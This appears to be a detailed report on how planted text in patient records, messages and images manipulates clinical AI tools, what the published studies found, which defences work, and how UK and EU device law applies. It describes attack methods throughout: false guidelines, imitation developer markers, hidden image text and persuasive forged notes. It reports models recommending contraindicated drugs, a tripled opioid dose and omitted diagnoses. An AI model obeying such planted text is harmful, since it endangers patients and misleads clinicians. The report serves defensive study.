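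Many clinical tools select entries by other rules. The Imperial pipeline would have passed a letter scanned during the admission to the model, but UC San Diego's chart-review tool would have excluded it unless the hospital had filed it as one of the few note types the tool read. How likely an entry is to reach the model therefore depends heavily on the product. A hospital can check this by adding a harmless marker sentence to test records and seeing whether it appears in the model's context.

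Some tools also search medical reference material. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, covers text planted in that material. One false document in a shared library could affect many patients, whereas a forged letter usually affects one.

### Does the model follow it?

Hauke and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real record. They took 50 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised American hospital records, and made three versions of each: one unaltered, one with a passage in the middle written to look like hospital guidance, and one with a passage at the end that imitated the markers around a developer's instructions. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. They tested Gemma 3, an older Google model that anyone can download.

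The planted text promoted nifedipine, a common blood pressure drug. The model never recommended nifedipine from the unaltered summaries, but recommended it in 35 of 50 cases with the false guidance and in all 50 with the imitation markers. In 30 of the 50 answers with the false guidance, the model cited a prescribing note from the institution, revealing the planted text. With the imitation markers, no answer mentioned any directive, and the model presented nifedipine as one of several reasonable options. Hauke and colleagues also placed faint text beneath 19 medical images, and the model then recommended nifedipine in 18 cases with the false guidance and 9 with the imitation markers.

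These rates are high, but the experiment used one document per patient, so the model had no other entries to compare it with. Recommending nifedipine is also not dangerous for most people. It would be harder to make a model recommend something that its training strongly discourages, or deny a fact that appears in five other notes.

In the oncology study, text inside medical images hid cancers. Clusmann and colleagues took 18 images of confirmed tumours, including CT scans, ultrasound pictures, endoscopy images and photographs of skin, and asked four models to describe them. They planted text that was meant to make the model overlook the tumour, either in the image itself, in the accompanying prompt or in the image before it. These are the results over 594 attacks, with all three positions combined:

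| Model (all since superseded) | Tumours missed without planted text | Tumours missed with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in the share of tumours missed, which for GPT-4o was 67 percentage points. This is a fairer measure than the 89%, since the model would have missed some of the tumours anyway. The first column also shows that the models read scans poorly even without an attack. Text in the preceding image did less harm than text in the image under review or in the prompt.

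Both experiments relied on instructions. The largest test of persuasive text is *MedMisBench*, which Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) built from 10,932 medical questions, many of them from exams. They asked 11 model configurations each question as it stood, then again with one false sentence that supported a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. An average of 51.5% of initially correct answers became wrong (the attack success rate). Most of these (45.4% of initially correct answers) changed to the option that the false sentence supported, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the effect.

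The apparent source of the sentence made a large difference:

| How the false sentence was framed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| As a patient's own belief or claim | 18.5% |
| As a plain statement with no source | 65.2% |
| As a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure | 69.5% |

Invented exceptions to a rule were the most effective content (64.1%), followed by altered thresholds and reference values (60.9%). Irrelevant but eye-catching details had far less effect (20.9%). For Mrs Hale, this suggests that a forged protocol explaining why her reaction doesn't count as an allergy would be more dangerous than a portal message in which she appears to deny having one. The models' doubt about patients also has a drawback, because patients are often right about their own allergies.

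The false text appeared next to an exam question, whereas a patient record would often contain something to contradict it. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of that situation by supplying a true sentence for the correct answer along with false sentences for all the others. The attack success rate dropped to 18.7%, and stayed below 10% for the stronger commercial models. Mrs Hale's allergy list would serve as the true sentence, provided that the tool retrieved it. But the true sentence in the experiment always addressed the question directly, and information in real records rarely does.

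Some of the changed answers may also have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was clearly still correct in 84.3% of them. In the rest, a competent reader might also have changed the answer, which would make the influence warranted. The panel also reviewed 89 replies for harm and found that 38.2% were wrong, had incorporated the false claim and could have caused serious harm. Wrong replies were much more common in that sample (84%) than in the benchmark as a whole, so the 38.2% figure is better evidence of how serious such errors can be than of how often they occur.

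The most widely quoted result comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025), which tested malicious text in patients' messages rather than in their records. The study simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Each model went through each of 12 scenarios three times with an attack and three times without. Software added the malicious text to the patient's message at the third turn. Some of the text drew on the patient's details, and some cited invented research or guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model gave an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation at the next turn.

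That happened in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice was still there two turns later. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 conversations with extremely high potential for harm, such as recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. But their list has five scenarios in that class, which would make 45 conversations, so they may have swapped this result with the 42 of 45 they report for the next lower harm class. Either way, the rate is above 90%.

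The overall figure also combines very different outcomes. In the five scenarios about recommending red ginseng, attacks succeeded in all 45 conversations, compared with 90% of the other 63. Because each model repeated the same 12 scenarios, the 108 conversations are much less informative than 108 different patients would be.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, five times each, with hidden instructions added to the user's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times out of five. This simulates the malicious browser extension well, but it is weak evidence about a letter in a patient's record, because models give a user's message more authority than they should give a document.

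Instructions in the system prompt, where developers put theirs, have even more authority. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used real patient notes but put their malicious instructions in the system prompt. The share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a vaccine fell from 88% to 6%, and its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%. These results show what could happen if someone tampered with the product itself. Following instructions well is part of what makes a model vulnerable. PMC-Llama, a small medical model, was less affected, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its poor grasp of the instructions in a prompt.

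No published medical test of this kind appears to cover a model released in the second half of 2026. The newest models tested are in MedMisBench, which includes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in February or March. Hauke and colleagues published in November but used older models, and *The Model Knows Better* (2026) concerns medical systems made of several cooperating models rather than new releases.

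Comparisons of earlier model generations give little reason to assume that newer models will resist manipulation better, though they may. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 less robust than Llama 2. In MedMisBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the original questions, yet one false sentence overturned 65.0% of its correct answers, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly but raised the attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%. A hospital would therefore need results for the exact model and settings its tool uses.

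### Would a clinician notice?

Hauke and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether physicians can spot manipulated answers. In a second task, they planted text telling the model to summarise each patient in a short, reassuring paragraph without diagnoses, abnormal results or drugs. Two physicians looked for manipulation in a sample of the answers, with written guidance on what it might look like but without the patient records. They flagged almost none of these summaries. They did better with the drug promotion in the image cases, where on average they flagged 87% of the answers for one type of planted text and 74% for the other.

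The physicians' artificial task made omissions almost impossible to see. The doctor who had looked after Mrs Hale for five days would surely question a discharge summary that didn't mention pneumonia. But the same doctor might well miss one absent allergy in an otherwise correct summary, and a GP who had never seen the hospital notes would be in much the same position as the two physicians. An attacker trying to avoid notice would therefore change as little as possible.

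Unintentional errors also get past busy staff. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes errors collected by a watchdog, including a note recording that a doctor had told a patient to continue Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. The note was fluent and plausible, so a quick glance before signing didn't reveal the error. A manipulated draft would look just as ordinary. Nobody has measured how often treating clinicians sign manipulated drafts when they have the whole record and their usual workload.

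### What has happened outside the laboratory

Prompt injection already occurs on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages in an archive of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight per million. Other sources brought the total to 11,722 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions found in the archive, often to protect their content or detect bots, while visitors' comments accounted for under 2%.

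Khodayari and colleagues also tested how well these instructions worked, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Models complied in at most 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when they also received its structure. The gap between these rates and the 94.4% in simulated consultations probably has several causes. Most of the web instructions came from a few generic templates, while the medical researchers tailored their text to each task and placed some of it where the user's messages normally go. The web results suggest that crude attempts usually fail, and that pipelines like Imperial's, which strip formatting from notes, could be discarding information that helps the model resist them. They provide little evidence about how often a skilled attacker targeting a particular patient would succeed.

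A search for known phrases can't find persuasive text, on the web or in a hospital. No comparable survey of patient records exists.

Security companies have found weaknesses in clinical products. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers saw a doctor use a popular AI scribe during an appointment in autumn 2025. Within two hours of starting to examine the product, the company's team had found an attack that combined hidden indirect prompt injection with a flaw in the service that produced the scribe's PDF files. This is HiddenLayer's own account, and the company sells protection against such attacks, but the product is in everyday use.

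The best-documented case involves Doctronic, an American telehealth company whose AI system renews some prescriptions in a pilot in Utah. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (4 March 2026) reported that testers from the security company Mindgard had given Doctronic's public chatbot fake regulatory updates. The chatbot then tripled the usual dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid. The testers typed the false updates themselves, so this was direct injection.

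Before a video consultation, the chatbot writes a summary for the physician. According to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, that summary recommended the tripled dose in the format of a normal clinical note. The system also stored the note and added it to the context of the same user's later chats, so the false dose returned without a further attack. The patient's claim now looked like a professional's entry. If the pattern in MedMisBench holds here, this change would make other models much more likely to accept it.

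The claim that the dose persisted between chats rests on Mindgard's evidence. Axios reported the altered dose and the risk to medical summaries, but described manipulation within a session. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* mentions the persistence, but it relays a Register report on the same research, so it is not an independent check.

Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Axios that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions before authorising them, except in the Utah pilot, which has separate rules. He also said that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Pavelle added that the pilot uses a different system from the one Mindgard tested. The pilot's system can only renew existing prescriptions for 190 listed drugs, can't alter doses,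 and sends anomalies to a physician. Mindgard's founder replied that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed. Doctronic and the Utah regulator both say the pilot doesn't put patients at risk.

Pavelle also said that the manipulation took place in a single session and changed nothing for other users. This is compatible with Mindgard's claim that the changes persisted only for the user who carried out the attack. If the restrictions work as described, they are a good answer to the fear that a chatbot could issue a dangerous prescription by itself, but they don't show whether a physician with only a few minutes would notice a false recommendation in the summary. Mindgard didn't test that, because it used its own accounts, had no consultations with real patients and requested no prescriptions.

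In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should continue only if the software could read the patient's existing record from an in-person provider. This would let the software compare a claimed dose with what other doctors had written, but it would also expose the software to every letter, scan and message in that record.

The lack of documented harm is only mildly reassuring, because harm caused by a successful persuasive entry would look like a clinical mistake. If Mrs Hale were given penicillin because a forged letter had caused her allergy to be left out of the summary, the hospital would probably conclude that a doctor had missed the allergy.

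## Which safeguards reduce the effect of manipulated entries, and what do they cost?

Filters and training can block most planted instructions, but they are much less effective against persuasive entries. In tests on exam questions, the most effective defence used a model to check each clinical judgment in the record against the patient's symptoms, history and test results. This cut the attack success rate to 4–7%, but it also deleted some true judgments, and it treats test results as fact even when they are forged.

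### Controlling and labelling entries

A hospital can limit who adds text to the record. It can give each member of staff a personal login, accept letters from other organisations only through verified channels, and keep documents that patients hand in away from the tool until someone has checked them. For Mrs Hale's scanned letter, the clerk could ask the cardiology department whether it sent the letter. Checking every document takes staff time. These controls also don't protect against people who are entitled to write in the record, such as a doctor hiding a mistake or the junior doctor who pasted in the apixaban plan. Excluding patients' messages would close one route for manipulated text, but the tool would then miss a patient's report of a new rash.

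Software can also label each entry with its author, its date and how it entered the record. The record system has to supply these labels, since a forger could type one into a document. Models respond to attribution. In MedMisBench, false claims misled them far less often when the claims were attributed to patients.

The same response makes a wrong label dangerous. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on cases that came with a wrong suggested diagnosis. When the prompt described the diagnosis as endorsed by a specialist, the odds that a model would adopt it were 2.92 times as high as when the suggestion had no source, and accuracy fell to 35.5%. If the software labels Mrs Hale's letter "cardiologist" because of its letterhead, it gives an unverified document a specialist's authority. The label "Scanned letter, sender not confirmed" would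 be more accurate.

Labels should also stay with text when someone copies or summarises it. In Mindgard's test of Doctronic, a false dose that the user typed reappeared in a clinical note, and a label showing that the dose came from a chat could have warned the physician. A label marked "copied from February 2024" would similarly warn a physician reading Mrs Hale's apixaban paragraph.

### Filters, warnings and training

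A filter examines text before it reaches the model, and blocks or removes anything that looks planted. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner compared filters with other defences in *The Model Knows Better*, published in October 2026. They took 591 exam questions about patients and added to each a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight types of passage, two gave the model instructions and six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study or a consensus among specialists.

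Their attack success rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the passage, but answered with the attacker's choice once the passage was there. These are the results for two freely downloadable models, each working alone:

| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| Markers around the record | 30.3% | 53.6% |
| Repeating the task after the record | 23.6% | 52.6% |
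| Warning that the record may contain instructions | 20.1% | 51.0% |
| DataSentinel (filter that blocks the whole record) | 18.7% | 29.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter that blocks the whole record) | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor (filter that removes the suspect text) | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign (a Llama model trained to resist) | not applicable | 48.9% |
| Checking judgments against findings | 4.1% | 5.6% |

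The filters performed differently on the two kinds of text, which the averages don't show. PromptGuard 2 stopped every passage that gave instructions but none that persuaded, so all six persuasive types succeeded as often with the filter as without it. PromptArmor caught some persuasive passages in these questions but flagged nothing in the persuasive texts from MedMisBench and MPIB. A filter strict enough to remove every persuasive passage would probably also remove the cardiologist's advice.

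If a filter blocks whole records, one planted sentence can stop a doctor from using the tool for that patient. This is more of a nuisance than a danger if the doctor can write the summary by hand. False alarms did not reduce accuracy on the exam questions, but hospital records contain many more legitimate instructions. The Imperial team's trouble with a filter for violent language shows how easily ordinary clinical text can trigger a filter.

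Routine use reveals little about whether a guardrail works against manipulated entries. *MHRA's AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes how Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, studied AI products with their manufacturers, including TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts notes. TORTUS's guardrail against prompt injection significantly reduced out-of-scope content in simulated tests but had no significant effect in live use. The MHRA attributes the lack of effect to real users not trying to manipulate the tool, so the live result doesn't show that the guardrail would fail against an attack. A hospital would have to plant test entries to find out.

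Developers can also add a warning or reminder to the prompt. In the exam experiment, a warning about instructions in the record helped Qwen somewhat and Llama hardly at all. Putting markers around the record made both models slightly worse.

Safety reminders did better in a study that Mount Sinai researchers published in *Communications Medicine* in September. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that the researchers gave 20 open models unsafe clinical instructions in 601 cases, 100 of them from real hospital data, and had the models choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Reminders to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

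The reminder removes about four in ten harmful choices and adds only a few words to the prompt. But this study tested an unsafe instruction, which a reminder can tell the model to question. A forged clinic letter contains no instruction, so the reminder may not help. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the model's answers did not all fall into the same category. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not estimate the risk in hospitals.

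A more general warning may help with false information. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an earlier experiment that put invented medical details into questions. Adding one line saying that the information might be inaccurate significantly reduced the number of answers that elaborated on those details. In a discharge summary, however, the same line could lead a model to hedge a true allergy as well as a false one. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* found that a prompt designed to reduce harm also made the advice less useful.

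Training works much better against embedded instructions. OpenAI built an automated attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), and trains its models to resist the attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on the company's own test, which means about one attack in 500 still succeeded.

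*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's lower score for Sol, another model in the same family as Astra. If both scores come from the same test, Sol fails nearly 14 times as often as Astra, so a hospital needs to know which model its supplier uses. *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), a blog post by a German IT company, gives a higher failure rate for Astra itself: 8.5% for injections hidden in documents and similar content, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

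The same model can get such different scores because tests use different attacks and count success differently. OpenAI's 99.79% is an average over single attempts. If an attacker made 100 attempts, each with an independent 0.21% chance of success, the probability that at least one would work would be $1-0.9979^{100}$, or about 19%.

These scores are also weak evidence of how well a model resists persuasive entries, because OpenAI defines indirect attacks as malicious instructions in outside content. A model could ignore every instruction in Mrs Hale's record and still be misled by a forged note about her allergy. Training against one kind of attack may even increase the risk from another. Meta-SecAlign was less likely than an ordinary Llama model to follow planted instructions or be misled by an invented study, but more likely to be misled by a false consensus among specialists (51.6% against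 44.9%). It was also less accurate on questions without an attack (76.5% against 83.2%).

### Checking judgments against findings

Some experimental medical systems have several AI agents discuss a case in the roles of different specialists. Sakib and colleagues tested two such systems against planted passages. With Qwen, the attack success rate fell from 28.7% for the model alone to 26.8% in one system and 21.7% in the other. With Llama, discussion raised the rate from 52.2% to 60.9%.

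Using a team of agents did not protect against the planted text, because every agent read it. In the Llama system, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases without an attack, and in almost two thirds of cases with one.

Asking a narrower question worked much better. When a model had followed the planted text, the researchers asked it whether the patient's findings supported that text. It rejected the text in 84–89% of these cases. The model evidently could detect most of the forgeries but did not do so while answering the main question.

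Their defence uses this in four steps. Suppose Mrs Hale returns in December with another chest infection, and a doctor asks an AI tool which antibiotic to give. Someone has added a recommendation for amoxicillin, a penicillin, to the scanned letter and attributed it to a specialist. The tool recommends amoxicillin.

1. **Separate findings from judgments.** A small model labels every sentence. Findings include symptoms, examination results, test results and past events, so Mrs Hale's facial swelling after penicillin is a finding. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions. The forged recommendation is a judgment, and so is the emergency doctor's choice of doxycycline.
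2. **See whether a judgment could have affected the answer.** A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the tool's answer or rules out an alternative. If there is none, the answer stands and the process ends. Here the forged passage supports amoxicillin, so the process continues.
3. **Check each judgment.** The larger model compares every judgment with the findings and with its own medical knowledge. It does not see the tool's answer, and its prompt tells it to disregard who is supposed to have made the claim. The amoxicillin recommendation should fail because of the facial swelling, and the choice of doxycycline should pass.
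4. **Decide again.** The software deletes the judgments that failed and runs the tool once more. Without the forged passage, the tool should choose an antibiotic that isn't a penicillin.

Separating the sentences first matters because otherwise the planted text becomes part of the evidence for itself. When the researchers skipped this step, the passage citing a specialist consensus succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%.

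With all four steps, the attack success rate on the exam questions was between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the system, and accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. A disproportionate share of the remaining successes came from instructions, which PromptGuard 2 is good at stopping. Nobody has tested the four steps together with that filter, but for the single Llama model, adding it might reduce the rate from 5.6% to about 2.5%, assuming that it stopped every instruction as before and changed nothing else.

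The defence did less well when models wrote free text. On MPIB, where one of the documents supplied with each question contained an unsafe recommendation, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%, perhaps partly because free-text answers can be harmful for reasons unrelated to the planted recommendation. Severe harm fell proportionally more, from 10.0% to 2.1%, in the one system for which the paper highlights it. Writing a discharge summary is more like this task than like choosing an exam answer, so 12–20% is the more cautious guide to what a hospital might see, although neither test used patient records.

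Attackers also succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked (3–14% of cases) or could see the system's answer and rewrite their text up to five times (27–35%). A patient typing into a chatbot could revise their text this way, but someone who posts a forged letter to a hospital usually can't see the resulting draft.

The most serious drawback is that the defence can also delete true judgments. To measure this, the researchers added a true note to each question, written in the style of the planted text but supporting the correct answer. One Qwen system scored 89% on the exam questions without the note, 98% with it, and 93% with both the note and the defence. On a much harder set, the figures were 37%, 83% and 52%. A specialist's advice was therefore more valuable on the harder questions, where the model was less accurate without it, and the defence was also more likely to delete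 it there.

Suppose the cardiologist had advised against a common drug because of a test result held only at the other hospital. Nothing in Mrs Hale's record would support the advice, so the model might remove it. Removing it from a discharge summary would itself be an error, because the GP needs to know what the cardiologist said. It would be safer to keep a judgment that fails the check and flag it for the doctor, but that version is also untested.

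The defence does not check whether findings are true. If the forged text reported that Mrs Hale had taken amoxicillin in October without a reaction, the small model would label this a finding, and the larger model could then use it to approve the recommendation. Sakib and colleagues place this problem outside the scope of their method and say that such data needs checking at its source. The genuine letter's statement that she has "no known drug allergies" would probably also count as a finding, because it is part of her history, and the method has no step for resolving its conflict with the allergy list.

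The check could still catch some honest mistakes, such as the copied plan to continue apixaban. That plan is a judgment, and the clinic note recording the end of the course is a finding that contradicts it. But the check would catch the mistake only if the tool had retrieved the clinic note.

The extra model calls are cheap for short texts. The checks use about 8,000 tokens per exam question, or roughly \$2 per 1,000 questions, plus a second answer when something is deleted. But the small model runs once per sentence, and a 206,000-word record might contain 14,000 sentences. A hospital could run the checks only on the entries the tool selects.

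### Other checks on the draft

A simpler check compares the finished text with its sources. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* describes a Turkish system that scores each answer for safety and for consistency with the medical evidence it retrieved. If the score is below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with a more cautious one. This should catch a drug that the model invented, but it could easily miss a wrong drug that an entry in the record supports, as with the copied apixaban plan.

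TORTUS has a check of this type, which removes made-up content, and the MHRA found that it worked equally well in simulation and in live use. When the guardrails were active, the share of live notes containing material outside the product's intended purpose fell from about 39% to 20%.

A checker that sees only the draft will miss most omissions. Hauke and colleagues had a second model check answers for signs of manipulation without giving it the record. When the planted text contained instructions for the summarising model to leave out diagnoses and abnormal results, the checker flagged at most 2 of 50 summaries. Giving the checker the record would help, since it could then check whether each important entry appears in the draft, but would also expose it to the planted text.

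The researchers also tried checking the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. They used another model to translate the activations into ordinary sentences, and gave these to the checker in place of the answer. The checker then detected 49 of 50 omissions when the planted text imitated hospital guidance, and 45 of 50 when it imitated the markers around a developer's instructions. It raised at most 2 false alarms in 50 unaltered cases.

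The checker detected only 7 of the 50 cases in which text with imitation markers promoted the blood pressure drug. In a Llama model, it flagged that attack no more often than it flagged unaltered records. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a hospital normally doesn't have when it uses a commercial model over the internet, so the supplier would have to run the check.

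### Limiting what the tool can do

A manipulated entry can't make a tool send messages, order tests or change prescriptions if the tool lacks those functions. The list of permitted drugs and the ban on altering doses in Doctronic's Utah pilot are limits of this kind. Ordinary software should enforce such limits, because a model may not follow a rule in its prompt. It should also keep patients' records apart. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites an experiment in which six models made 1.2 million calls to tools in a record system and frequently failed to detect that the patient's identity didn't match. A discharge summary tool working on Mrs Hale's record should be technically unable to open anyone else's.

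Limiting the actions a tool can take makes it less useful. An agent that may only suggest blood tests saves a GP less time than one that books them. These limits also can't prevent harm from the text a tool writes, such as a summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy.

For some items, the hospital's software can write the summary entry instead of the model. It could copy Mrs Hale's allergies straight from the allergy list, so that text in a scanned letter could not cause them to be left out. However, allergy lists can be out of date, and a new rash may be recorded only in a nurse's note. The model should therefore be able to propose additions for the doctor to confirm, but not to delete anything.

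### What clinicians notice

Suppliers often present review by a clinician as the final safeguard, but it is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* measured how often physicians followed a model's wrong diagnosis in radiology cases. When the model gave its standard answer, they followed it in 25–31% of cases. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice in 63–80%. The layout of a draft could therefore affect how many errors its reader catches, so a hospital should test review with the screen its doctors will use.

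Those physicians at least had a diagnosis to disagree with, whereas a missing allergy gives the reader nothing to question.

Clinicians can also disregard good advice, so adding a warning whenever a safeguard finds something suspicious isn't enough. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, an AI tool raised red alerts when it judged that what a clinician had documented was incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of the tool's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Mrs Hale's doctor might click past a warning that her letter contradicts the allergy list, particularly if most of the day's earlier warnings had been trivial.

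Review may also weaken over time. TORTUS scored 0.989 out of 1 for precision in live use, and participants in the MHRA's workshops pointed out that users may check such a product less carefully as they come to trust it. The regulator concluded that human oversight can change over a product's life and that manufacturers who rely on oversight should monitor it. This was expert opinion, not a measurement, but a decline is plausible. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred drafts has little reason to search the next one, and a manipulated entry may affect only one draft in thousands.

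Doctors would be more likely to catch errors if the software asked them to confirm a few high-risk items instead of a whole page. For Mrs Hale, it could show the draft's allergy line beside the pharmacist's 2009 entry, and the apixaban line beside both the ward note and the 2024 clinic note. Comparing short pieces of text is easier than noticing that something is missing. The software would need to choose these items by fixed rules, because a model affected by the forged text might also leave the allergy off the checklist.

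## What do medical device and AI laws require on robustness to input?

Medical device and AI laws in Britain, the European Union and the United States set general requirements for manufacturers to control risks, but none limits how often a manipulated entry may change a tool's output. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. That rule won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it won't cover ordinary devices in the lowest risk class. In Great Britain, many tools that only draft text for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

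### When a tool counts as a medical device

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, the manufacturer's labelling, instructions for use and promotional materials are the evidence of that intention, so two identical programs can have a different legal status if their manufacturers describe them differently.

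Such a pair appears in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which the regulator issued as guidance on 29 July. Ambient voice technology is another name for AI scribes, some of which also read the patient record. These are five of the guidance's nine examples:

| What the manufacturer offers | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| A summary of a consultation, for the clinician to edit | No |
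| The same summary, with a claim that it guides diagnosis and treatment planning | Yes |
| A discharge summary drafted from sources such as the patient record, for the clinician to edit | No |
| A summary with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Software that decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician | Yes |

A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" doesn't change the answer if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

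A tool that only drafts Mrs Hale's discharge summary would match the third row, provided its manufacturer doesn't intend it to "derive or recommend any new information" that would affect her doctor's decisions. The guidance covers voice products, and the MHRA describes it as its current thinking rather than binding law. But the reasoning seems to apply equally to a tool that uses the patient record and takes no voice input.

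The condition about new information could discourage some safeguards. Showing the ward note about apixaban beside the 2024 clinic note presents existing information, while concluding that Mrs Hale should stop taking the drug is a recommendation. A check that judges which entry is right, like the one Sakib and colleagues tested on exam questions, falls between the two. The MHRA accepts reminders about missing data as administrative, but none of its examples covers a tool that decides between conflicting entries. A cautious manufacturer might leave out such a check to keep its product from being classed as a device.

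If a forged letter steered a summary tool into recommending amoxicillin, the tool would not become a medical device, because the MHRA says that unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new intended purpose. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to keep their products within the stated purpose. TORTUS's live notes show that this can be hard, even with guardrails.

### Who checks the evidence

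British law puts medical devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk). From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called an approved body must certify the device before the manufacturer can sell it. According to a UK government summary, *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), approved bodies review matters such as clinical evidence, risk management, quality systems and instructions for use.

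For most class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the regulations and registers it with the MHRA. The declaration is a legal commitment that the manufacturer must support with evidence, but no outside body examines that evidence before the product goes on sale. A hospital that is told a tool is a class I device therefore knows that the manufacturer has accepted legal responsibility for it, but not whether anyone has tested it on a forged letter.

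The software's class depends mainly on how directly it contributes to a diagnosis. Software that allows "direct diagnosis", which includes providing decisive information for a diagnosis, is in class IIa or higher. A tool that calculated Mrs Hale's probability of having a pulmonary embolism, for her doctors to rely on in choosing treatment, would be in class IIa. Software that meets none of the more specific rules is in class I.

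This boundary is hard to apply to language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports a discussion in February 2026 between regulators, clinicians, manufacturers and others. The participants found it unclear whether telling a user "you are anaemic" is a direct diagnosis if "you have low iron" is not. A small difference in wording could therefore determine whether an independent body reviews the evidence.

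British device law gives assessors little guidance on record content. Its safety requirements come from an older EU directive, under which software must be "validated according to the state of the art". An assessor could reasonably argue that the state of the art now includes tests with manipulated entries, since researchers have published many successful attacks. But the requirement doesn't mention such entries, describe a test for them or set a threshold.

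The July guidance does not mention prompt injection. It names hallucination as a known hazard and tells manufacturers to reduce known hazards and foreseeable misuse by design before resorting to warnings. A manufacturer could treat prompt injection as another known hazard.

### What falls away when a tool is not a device

Manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale. Under rules the MHRA introduced in June 2025, they must have a surveillance plan, report serious incidents to the regulator and investigate them. They must also correct faults, send safety notices to affected customers and report significant increases in lesser incidents. As the MHRA confirms in its workshop report, none of these duties applies to a product that isn't a device.

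Suppose a summary tool leaves out Mrs Hale's penicillin allergy because of a line in a scanned letter, and she has a severe reaction. If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer must investigate, and other hospitals should receive a warning if the fault could affect them. Device law doesn't require the manufacturer to do either if the tool isn't a medical device, and each hospital might dismiss its case as a doctor's oversight. The lack of investigations and warnings is especially serious for manipulated entries, because one hospital is unlikely to see enough cases to recognise a pattern.

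The loss of scrutiny before sale is smaller. TORTUS, for instance, had itself declared its product class I, so no approved body would have had to examine it.

Doctors' organisations have objected to the guidance. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) points out that suppliers previously needed class I registration to join the NHS's list of self-certified voice products. It also argues that these tools do more than transcribe, because they "identify, interpret and prioritise" information. This argument is even stronger for tools that read records, because selecting a small fraction of a patient's notes determines which facts the doctor will see in the draft, and that selection can matter as much as a recommendation.

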